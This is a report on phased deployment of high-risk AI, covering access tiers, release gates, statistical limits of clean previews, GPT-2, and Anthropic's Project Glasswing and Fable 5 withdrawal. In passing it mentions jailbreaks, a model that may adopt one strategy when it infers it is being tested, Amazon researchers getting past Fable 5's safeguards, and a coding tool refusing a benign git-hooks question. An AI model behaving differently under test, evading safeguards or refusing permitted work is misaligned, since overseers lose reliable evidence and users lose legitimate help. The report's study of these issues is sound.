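# Phased deployment of high-risk AI systems and the feedback between vendors, regulators and enterprise users

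## How phased deployment works and what a small first phase can show

Phased deployment means introducing an AI system in steps, each with more users, more permitted uses or less supervision than the one before. A vendor (the company that develops or supplies the system) might let a dozen organisations use a new model for a few weeks, then review what went wrong before selling it to everyone. A medical regulator might require a doctor to check every decision an AI system makes at first, and only a sample later. Phasing is useful because tests before release miss some problems, and an unforeseen failure does less damage when the system has few users.

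The vendor can also fix the failure between phases, but only if it turns up among the first users, which is unlikely for rare harms. Somebody then has to notice it and tell a person who can change the system, its safeguards or its rules, and that person has to act. This route is usually called a feedback loop.

### Four dials

A vendor can widen access to an AI system by changing who may use it, what they may use it for, which safeguards apply, or how closely a human supervises the result. Vendors adjust these four things separately, and sometimes loosen one while tightening another.

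Access can range from a few named organisations to anyone who accepts the terms. Vendors can also restrict what the system is used for. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the example of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. OpenAI generally allowed users to extract keywords from a passage, prohibited spam, and decided case by case whether to allow writing social media posts.

Safeguards include query limits and safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. A classifier can err by blocking a legitimate request (a false positive) or by missing a jailbreak, a prompting technique that gets past a model's safeguards.

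In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose a supervision scale from 0 to 4. At level 0, the system only answers prompts. At level 1 it uses tools with human confirmation, at level 2 it carries out plans with human checkpoints, and at level 3 it works for long periods with delegated authority. At level 4, it can acquire resources or modify its own deployment. Toh and Jain use the scale to rate systems, but an enterprise user (an organisation that uses a vendor's AI system in its own work) can also use it to choose how closely to supervise a system, since the same model can often run at level 1 or level 3.

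A developer can substitute one kind of restriction for another. If it doesn't want its model making medical diagnoses, it could remove medicine from the training data or, as Shevlane points out, vet users and turn away anyone who wants the model for diagnosis. Trusted access applies the same principle by giving verified users capabilities that the vendor blocks for everyone else. A later phase therefore need not be looser in every respect, and vendors often tighten safeguards when they expand access from a few vetted users to the general public.

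### The sequence and its gates

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) describes the stages that many general-purpose models go through. The company's own staff use the model first, followed by trusted outside testers. The company then runs A/B tests, in which a fraction of ordinary users get the new version, and releases the model in certain products or countries. The last stage is general availability, when any customer who accepts the terms can use the model. Google may start with internal testing and trusted testers, open the model to a small part of its user base, and then expand by country and language, with extra testing before under-18s get access.

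Limited previews became prominent in 2026. They are a more formal stage before general availability, in which only selected organisations can use a model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview both had one. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines Claude Mythos Preview, which finds and exploits software flaws. The model's limited preview, Project Glasswing, began with twelve launch partners.

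Outsiders know least about the first stage of deployment, when a company uses a system internally. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that companies often run the most advanced systems internally before anyone else sees them, and that little is known about how they decide on such use. The "first phase" that a vendor announces usually comes after this internal use.

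A gate is the point between two phases at which someone with authority allows, delays or refuses the next phase. A working gate needs an exit criterion (the evidence or condition required to proceed, ideally stated in advance), a decision-maker, and a way to reverse the decision if it turns out badly.

The version of Anthropic's safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) states when the company may deploy a model and who decides. It may deploy a model if the model's capabilities are "sufficiently far away" from set thresholds, or if the model has passed a threshold but a stronger set of safeguards is in place. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, with considerable discretion over what counts as "sufficiently far away". They share the decision and the underlying report with the board before going ahead.

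Companies also differ in how they use thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues find that some withhold release or halt development when a system crosses a threshold, while others require stronger safeguards before release. They add that companies often leave out a safety margin for errors in the assessment itself.

An exit criterion can also be met for the wrong reason. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a software release gate that passed on checks it never ran, because it counted violations and checks that don't run produce none. The remedy is to add a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release, and to report how many cases the check covered. A vendor that moves to the next phase because a preview produced no incident reports risks the same error, since the lack of reports may only mean that nobody was looking for incidents.

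Toh and Jain compare three arrangements for who decides. Developers can apply their own frameworks, which is fast but lacks independent verification. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which carries more authority but is slower and less precise. They prefer the third, an independent evaluation body that certifies systems against published criteria.

How far a vendor can reverse a deployment depends mostly on where the model runs. A vendor that hosts a model on its own servers can slow a customer's use of it, cut off access, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. It can do none of this to a copy that a user has downloaded.

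### Two meanings of "high-risk"

People call an AI system high-risk because of either how it is used or what it can do. EU law bases the classification on use, so a system that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even if the model inside it is small and old. Under company frameworks, which focus on capability, a model that can find and exploit software flaws is dangerous regardless of who has it or why they bought it. This second sense applies mainly to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

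Which controls matter depends on whether the danger lies in how a system is used or in what it can do. If the danger lies in the use, it makes sense to restrict the uses and keep a human in charge, and the sector's existing regulator has an obvious role. One option is a regulatory sandbox, in which a firm tests a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with some rules relaxed. Restricting the declared use helps less if the danger lies in the capability, because users can lie about their purpose. The vendor then has to control who gets access and what the safeguards block.

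Some schemes cover both highly capable systems and systems used in high-risk domains. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) measures state capacity partly by whether approval, licensing or filing requirements apply to "high-risk or frontier" systems. Toh and Jain rate a system on several axes, including its capability and the domain where it will be used, and let the highest rating decide how restricted access should be. A frontier model that a hospital uses for triage would be high-risk in both capability and domain.

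### Who knows what

Phased deployment relies on the parties sharing information, because each has only some of it. The vendor has its test results and, if it hosts the model, logs of what users asked and what the model answered, but it often doesn't know what happened next. If a model's summary of a contract leaves out a clause, the log shows a fluent summary, and only the enterprise user finds out, possibly months later, that it was wrong. When customers run the model elsewhere, the vendor may not have the logs either. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, told Wan and colleagues that they lack key information from deployers about how, and how much, people use their models.

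The enterprise user sees failures in real work, including legitimate requests that the safeguards blocked, but can't easily tell whether the fault lies in the model or in its own set-up. It also doesn't know whether other customers have the same trouble. A regulator could find out, because it can look across firms and compel them to answer, which neither a vendor nor a customer can do to its competitors.

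In practice, the information available after release is patchy. Ziosi and colleagues sort the information that could be shared into data on where firms have integrated a model, data on how people use the resulting applications, and reports of incidents and wider effects. Much of it is shared voluntarily and in incompatible formats. Ziosi and colleagues note that central reporting of flaws could help regulators spot patterns of failure, which is the main thing a regulator can add to what the vendor and customer already know.

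### From GPT-2 to structured access

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI had built it in four sizes and worried that people could use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate online abuse. The company released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), in February. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's own account of the release.

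OpenAI used the nine months for study and gave four outside institutions research access to the model. Among them, Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could use the model. OpenAI also monitored online forums, where it found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues listed this minimal evidence of misuse among their reasons for releasing the two largest versions, along with the benefits they had seen from the smaller ones. They also admitted that OpenAI's monitoring couldn't rule out misuse by highly skilled groups such as state-sponsored actors, because these groups don't plan on public forums.

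OpenAI could not reverse any stage of GPT-2's release, since anyone could keep a copy of each version. Withholding the full model also limited access only for a time, because students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

Shevlane argues that OpenAI chose the wrong way to limit misuse. Model size is a very imprecise control, because a smaller model is worse at everything, including writing fake news. Shevlane's alternative, structured access, keeps the model on the developer's servers and lets users work with it only in limited ways. The developer can then set rules, watch for violations, and withdraw a capability that proves harmful. This gives a lot of power to companies with a commercial interest in the outcome. Shevlane accepts this concern and answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, which is reasonable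 but only helps where they actually do so.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, places release options on a six-level scale: fully closed, staged release, access through a hosted interface, access through an API (a connection for other software), downloadable, and fully open. In one of Solaiman's examples, a staged release broke down. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the model's weights (its learned parameters) later, but they leaked after 12 days. Solaiman estimates that serious research on social effects takes at least weeks, and sometimes years. The scale doesn't capture everything that phasing now involves, because a model can go from a preview with twelve customers to general availability while staying at the API level.

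Companies still vary in how much of this they disclose. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored in 2025, seven disclosed the stages of a model's release and seven disclosed their risk thresholds. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether some users get specialised access and roughly how many do.

### What a clean first phase shows

If a preview runs for a month and nothing goes wrong, a rule of thumb from medicine, the "rule of three", can estimate how high the rate of failures might still be. After *n* cases without an event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*, as long as *n* is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had yet to see a disastrous complication.

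The derivation is short. If each use fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* clean uses in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small *p*, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$.

Multiplying the bound by the number of later uses shows what it means at scale. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to turn a measured failure rate into an expected number of failures.

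| Uses without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million later uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A thousand uses without a failure are therefore compatible with anywhere from zero to 3,000 failures in the next million. The bound is the highest rate that the data don't exclude, and the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that regulatory guidance calls for the rule and that the rule can make unobserved side effects look more frequent than they are.

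By the same rule, a vendor needs about 300,000 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that occurs once in 100,000 uses. With 1,000 uses, the chance is about 1%. Drug researchers plan studies this way. In the protocol for *Safety and Effectiveness of Motherwort Injection for Hemostasis and Menstrual Regulation*, researchers calculated that they needed about 3,800 patients to see one case of a reaction that occurs in 0.079% of patients. They chose to enrol 20,000, partly because a single case is little evidence of how common a reaction is or who is at risk.

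A few large firms running AI agents could reach 300,000 uses quickly. But the rule only holds if those uses are independent and resemble later uses, and a small preview is likely to violate both conditions.

The exact formula assumes that each use is an independent trial, which may not be true. Suppose ten customers each run one standard prompt 100 times, and a given prompt either always triggers the fault or never does. 1,000 uses without a fault then amount to only ten independent trials, and the formula allows a failure rate of up to 26%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) raises a problem peculiar to AI. If a model infers that it is being tested and adopts a single strategy for the whole test, all its answers depend on that one choice, and further prompts add much less evidence than the same number of independent trials would.

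The bound applies only to people and tasks like those in the sample. Project Glasswing's launch partners included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* notes that they were not selected at random. A clean record among them would be little evidence of how the system would perform at a small clinic with no security staff. The bound is also higher for subgroups within a preview. If only 50 of 1,000 uses were in Spanish, the bound for Spanish is 6%.

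The problem is worst for misuse. Kaur stresses that a harm rate depends on who is probing the model and how, as well as on the model itself. If nobody in a vetted group tries to get help with an attack, the preview will record zero successful attacks whether the safeguards are excellent or useless. That result is therefore no evidence of how well the safeguards work, and a longer preview with the same people won't help.

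A small first phase can reveal false positives because vetted users regularly send legitimate requests. If a classifier wrongly blocks 2% of these, about twenty of every 1,000 requests will be blocked, giving the affected users a reason to complain. But if the vendor relaxed the classifiers for the preview, as trusted access often involves, it learns little about how they will perform for the public. Security professionals also send requests that look like attacks, so their false-positive rate is probably higher than other users'.

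Evidence about misuse has to come from people who try to cause it. Before release, these are red-teamers, whom the vendor or a government asks to attack the model. Kaur calculates that skilled attackers can provide as much evidence as a great many ordinary tests. In an illustrative case, a campaign has a 90% chance of breaking an unsafe model and a 10% chance of breaking a safe one. If the campaign fails once, the vendor learns as much as it would from about 4,400 clean prompts on a fixed list aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm. The campaign is informative because the two rates differ. The vendor would learn nothing from a method that broke safe and unsafe models equally often, however high its success rate.

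Red-teamers only approximate the people who would misuse a model. Most of those people first get access at general availability, when a mistake also reaches the most users. The vendor therefore most needs to be able to reverse the release at this stage, for which the preview provides the least evidence about misuse.

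## Project Glasswing: Anthropic gives a model to selected defenders first

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most advanced model at the time, and said it had no plans to make it generally available. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software so they could look for security flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. It added about 150 organisations in June, and in October it let security teams and individual researchers apply for access to a successor model.

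### The case for a head start

The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), explains why the company held the model back. Mythos Preview could find flaws that a program's developers didn't know about and write exploits that used such flaws to break in. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, it found a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. In FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in Linux to give an ordinary user's account full control of the machine. The software's maintainers had fixed all of these flaws by the time of the announcement.

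A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both defenders, who fix them, and attackers, who exploit them. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. If maintainers get such a model first, they can fix the flaws it finds, leaving fewer for an attacker who gets a similar model later. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls this "differential access".

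The plan only works if the capability is real, access stays with the defenders, and fixes reach users before similar models reach attackers. Getting the fixes to users in time turned out to be the hardest part.

Critics doubted the capability from the start. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared the launch with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and saw "elements of a publicity stunt" in it. Anthropic stood to gain from a reputation for having the most powerful model, and outsiders could check very little, because 99% of the serious flaws it reported were still unfixed and therefore secret. For many of them, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, which would let it prove later that it had known about a flaw in April but did not let readers verify the flaw in the meantime.

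Outside tests have since supported the claim, though the launch was certainly good publicity too. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the model on two simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one of them in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. Epoch AI, a research group, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in developing exploits.

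### Who got the model, and on what terms

The twelve launch partners, counting Anthropic, were mostly large technology companies, but also included the Linux Foundation and two security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic chose more than 40 other organisations because they build or maintain critical software. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme.

Partners could access the model directly from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), Amazon offered the model in a single US region to organisations on an "allow-list", and its account managers contacted them. Amazon prioritised open-source maintainers and companies whose services affect hundreds of millions of users.

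Anthropic expected partners to search their own code for flaws, test compiled programs without seeing the source code, secure laptops and other devices, and run penetration tests (authorised attacks on their own systems). It set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The split between credits and donations looks lopsided in hindsight, since finding flaws soon proved much easier than fixing them.

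Partners agreed to share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able", which is a weak obligation. Anthropic's own commitment was slightly firmer. It promised to report publicly within 90 days and published its first results after 45.

In the announcement, Anthropic said it wanted to eventually offer models of this class to everyone, once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It didn't say what test the safeguards would have to pass. It planned to try them out on a forthcoming Claude Opus model that posed less risk, which was sensible because a preview among vetted defenders provides little evidence about misuse.

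The public trial on Opus soon produced false positives. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes how Anthropic's coding tool refused a question about configuration options for git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share their work. The tool cited a possible violation of the usage policy. Anthropic started the Cyber Verification Program with the same Opus release to let security professionals apply for looser safeguards. The program began as a remedy for false positives and later became the main route to Mythos.

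### 150 more organisations

The June expansion covered organisations in more than 15 countries and brought in industries that the first group mostly lacked, including power, water, healthcare and communications. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on a partner could, in most cases, affect more than 100 million people.

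The company said it had worked with existing partners, maintainers and the US government before expanding, but it cited no result from the first two months to justify doing so. It also declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were among them.

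Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that, by then, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. It objects that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. For example, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which were on the launch list, sell security products and got the model before most of their competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also on the list, sell access to Claude.

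Anthropic could reply, probably correctly, that many of these companies would rank near the top by reach, because a flaw in their software would endanger an enormous number of people. But it hadn't published a ranking, so a company that didn't get in couldn't tell whether it had fallen short on reach, security or commercial importance to Anthropic. In the launch announcement, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be better placed to run such work. The October rules partly address the complaint by letting companies apply against published criteria.

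A larger membership also creates more ways for the wrong people to get access to the model. Every partner has employees whose accounts an attacker could steal, and the attacker would then get the same help from the model as a defender. The later access rules cover this risk in much more detail than the launch announcement did.

### From a finding to a patch

A partner that finds a flaw in its own software can check the finding, write a fix (a patch) and ship it without asking anyone. This part of the project seems to have gone well. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that Mozilla, while testing the model, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical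 severity, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. After a month, the partners together had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

Open-source software takes longer, because the people who find the flaws usually can't fix them. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and handled each finding in the following steps:

1. The model reports a possible flaw and estimates its severity.
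2. Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduces the flaw and assesses the severity again.
3. The reviewer checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report.
4. The maintainers receive the report privately and write a patch.
5. Anthropic publishes the details, normally after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.
6. Users install the update, and only then are they safe from the flaw.

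By 22 May, the model had rated 6,202 of its open-source findings as high or critical, and reviewers had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. The model was therefore better at recognising flaws than at judging their severity. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which assumes that the unchecked findings would be confirmed at the same rate.

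Maintainers had patched 75 of the estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number: most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Many of them are volunteers who were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

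This problem is smaller for companies that fix their own code. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on the weaker Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

Anthropic's public dashboard shows the later figures, which cover flaws of every severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded those for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November. The November total comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), an audit by a security company.

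| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings by the model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of disclosed flaws | 6% | 12% |

The patched share doubled, but the number of disclosed flaws without a known patch roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. The 90-day window can no longer explain the gap. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws that maintainers knew about in May, about 970 of those flaws, or 61%, would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Unannounced patches, duplicates and withdrawn reports account for some of these, but probably not most.

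VulnCheck is harsher, counting only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings and calling this "a staggering failure". The comparison exaggerates the problem, because maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about, and Anthropic had disclosed fewer than one finding in seven. The 217 comes from Anthropic's detailed public ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patches for the same date. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger also leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. VulnCheck's criticism of the trend is better supported, since the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes between September and November.

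VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could attribute to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was overblown. That may be right, but the number would also be low if defenders were patching the flaws in time.

In October, Anthropic published a much larger figure for the partners. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, plus 5,500 from open-source scanning. More than 33,000 of the combined total were high or critical. The partner figure comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The announcement doesn't include the number of these 129,000 vulnerabilities that the partners had fixed. That number matters most for the head-start argument,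 because an attacker can still exploit a flaw that a company has found but not fixed.

### What Anthropic changed

Information from the first phase led to changes. Anthropic collected the partners' methods into a set of tools, including software that maps a codebase, divides the search among several AI agents and sorts the results. It offered the tools to other security teams on request. Cisco published a specification based on its own system.

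The maintainers' complaints had a larger effect. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them. In August, it announced a $35 million fund for organisations that help open-source projects patch their code (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The fund provides Claude credits, which help with drafting patches but don't pay volunteers for the time they spend reviewing them.

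Anthropic had its own bottleneck in human review. By October, people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's reports straight to projects that sign up, with no human check. Some maintainers had already asked for unchecked reports in the spring and had received 1,129 by 22 May.

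OSS Scanner shortens Anthropic's queue by giving the checking to maintainers. VulnCheck looked at 34 published reports to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. The curl developers had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. One project is a small sample, but six confirmed out of 25 assessed is far below the 90% or more that Anthropic reports for findings reviewers have checked. Anthropic says on its *OSS Scanner* page that the service is for projects that already keep up with serious reports, so overloaded projects need some other kind of help.

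The US government's Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse for security flaws that AI finds. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered its promises overblown, although it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

### Access to the later Mythos models

In June, Anthropic upgraded Glasswing members to Mythos 5 and released Fable 5, a public version with stronger safeguards. A US export-control order then interrupted access to Mythos 5 until the government cleared it for trusted defenders late that month (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*).

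In August, Anthropic tried widening access differently, by sharing the model's results without sharing the model. Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes. They couldn't give the model instructions, so they couldn't ask it for an exploit. A person had to approve every patch. Anthropic reasoned that most of the risk comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user try to steer the model.

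Anthropic then opened direct access to Mythos 5.1 to applicants on 6 October and divided its verification programme into three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Mythos 5.2 joined the programme after its release, which TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates to 9 November. Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the current rules.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
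|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Main evidence | Identity and a description of the work | Also a record of security testing | Also authority to test such systems, and a reason why Red Team Access is insufficient |
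| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The gap between the first two tiers is large. In a test reported by The Hacker News, Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 on 50 simulated cyberattack tasks. For ordinary users, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 tasks with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards.

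On this test, a Red Team account gave its user everything the model could do. At that level, Anthropic protects the public by knowing who the user is and what they are doing. The application rules reflect this. A small penetration-testing firm with no accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent client work. Organisations in the upper two tiers must run background checks and restrict the devices their staff use. Even Defense Access requires multi-factor login, which must be phishing-resistant from 15 December.

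Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and the mass destruction of data at every tier. Approved users may work only on their own organisation's systems unless Anthropic separately approves a service for clients. Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default to watch for misuse, although some customers are exempt. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

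The rules don't name any eligible or excluded countries. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) page says the company considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access and are working to make more organisations eligible in the US and abroad. For current models, existing Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new review.

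Nationality has mattered more in practice than the written rules suggest. After the June interruption, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, notes that Mythos 5.1 was open only to some verified US organisations until October. On 30 November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced the newest route, which serves verified US public-sector teams through an Amazon cloud region built for government work.

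Access has become cheaper as well as wider. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the original preview's price.

### How long the head start lasted

The advantage of having Mythos Preview shrank within months, partly because of Anthropic's own releases. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 let users search source code for vulnerabilities, although its safeguards still blocked penetration testing and exploit writing. The later Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 67.6% on the CyScenarioBench cyberattack test, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but each company used its own set of tasks, so their scores are only loosely comparable.

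The defenders' head start ends when attackers can freely use a model of this class, whether through weak safeguards, a stolen account or a downloadable version. A rival company that builds such a model doesn't necessarily end it, because that company may restrict access too. AppSec Santa (2026) noted that OpenAI did so with its own security model on 30 April, after criticising Anthropic's limits.

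How much defenders gained in the meantime depended on whether they had people to act on the findings. Mozilla could fix 271 flaws in one version of its browser. Booz Allen, a US government contractor, had one analyst review eight production systems in twelve days, work it says would normally take a larger team several months. An open-source project with two volunteers got only a list of flaws, or was still waiting for one while Anthropic's reviewers worked through the backlog.

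VulnCheck warned in September that the longer findings sat in that backlog, the more likely someone else was to discover them first. By November, Anthropic had marked about 1,650 findings as duplicates, up from two. Some of the jump may be bookkeeping, since Anthropic updates its ledger in large, infrequent batches. But if other researchers are finding the same flaws, attackers with a comparable model could find them too.

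## Claude Fable 5: a model withdrawn three days after release and then restored

The order that interrupted access to Mythos 5 in June also took down Claude Fable 5, the public version of the same model. The US government therefore intervened after the model was generally available, when a vendor usually has no more release checks to pass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the main dates.

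| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreign nationals' access to both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected US organisations |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
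| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

### How a rule about foreign nationals shut out everyone

The directive, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern time on a Friday. From then on, the company needed a government licence to give any foreign national access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and imposed the requirement "until further notice". Because that phrase set no conditions for lifting the requirement, Anthropic had to find out in negotiations what would satisfy the government.

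The rule also applied inside the United States, because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). Anthropic needed a licence to serve a German engineer on a work visa in Chicago, just as it did to serve one in Berlin. It also needed a licence for its own foreign employees.

A vendor can estimate a user's location from their internet connection, but this doesn't reveal their nationality. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for all customers, which was the only way it could be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

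A nationality check at login wouldn't have solved the problem for businesses. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected companies, points out that a company's coding tools, sales software or AI agents may call a model in the background. A foreign employee could therefore use Fable 5 without logging in to an Anthropic product or knowing which model they were using.

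The government could act this quickly because it used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a single company that it needs a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that no interagency review took place (S&P Global, 2026).

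The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the department the power to regulate remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority.

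### From Amazon to the government to Anthropic

The information behind the order came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. As a Glasswing partner, Amazon could easily have reported the problem to Anthropic. Anthropic's timeline begins when the government learned of the report and leaves out when Anthropic first saw it.

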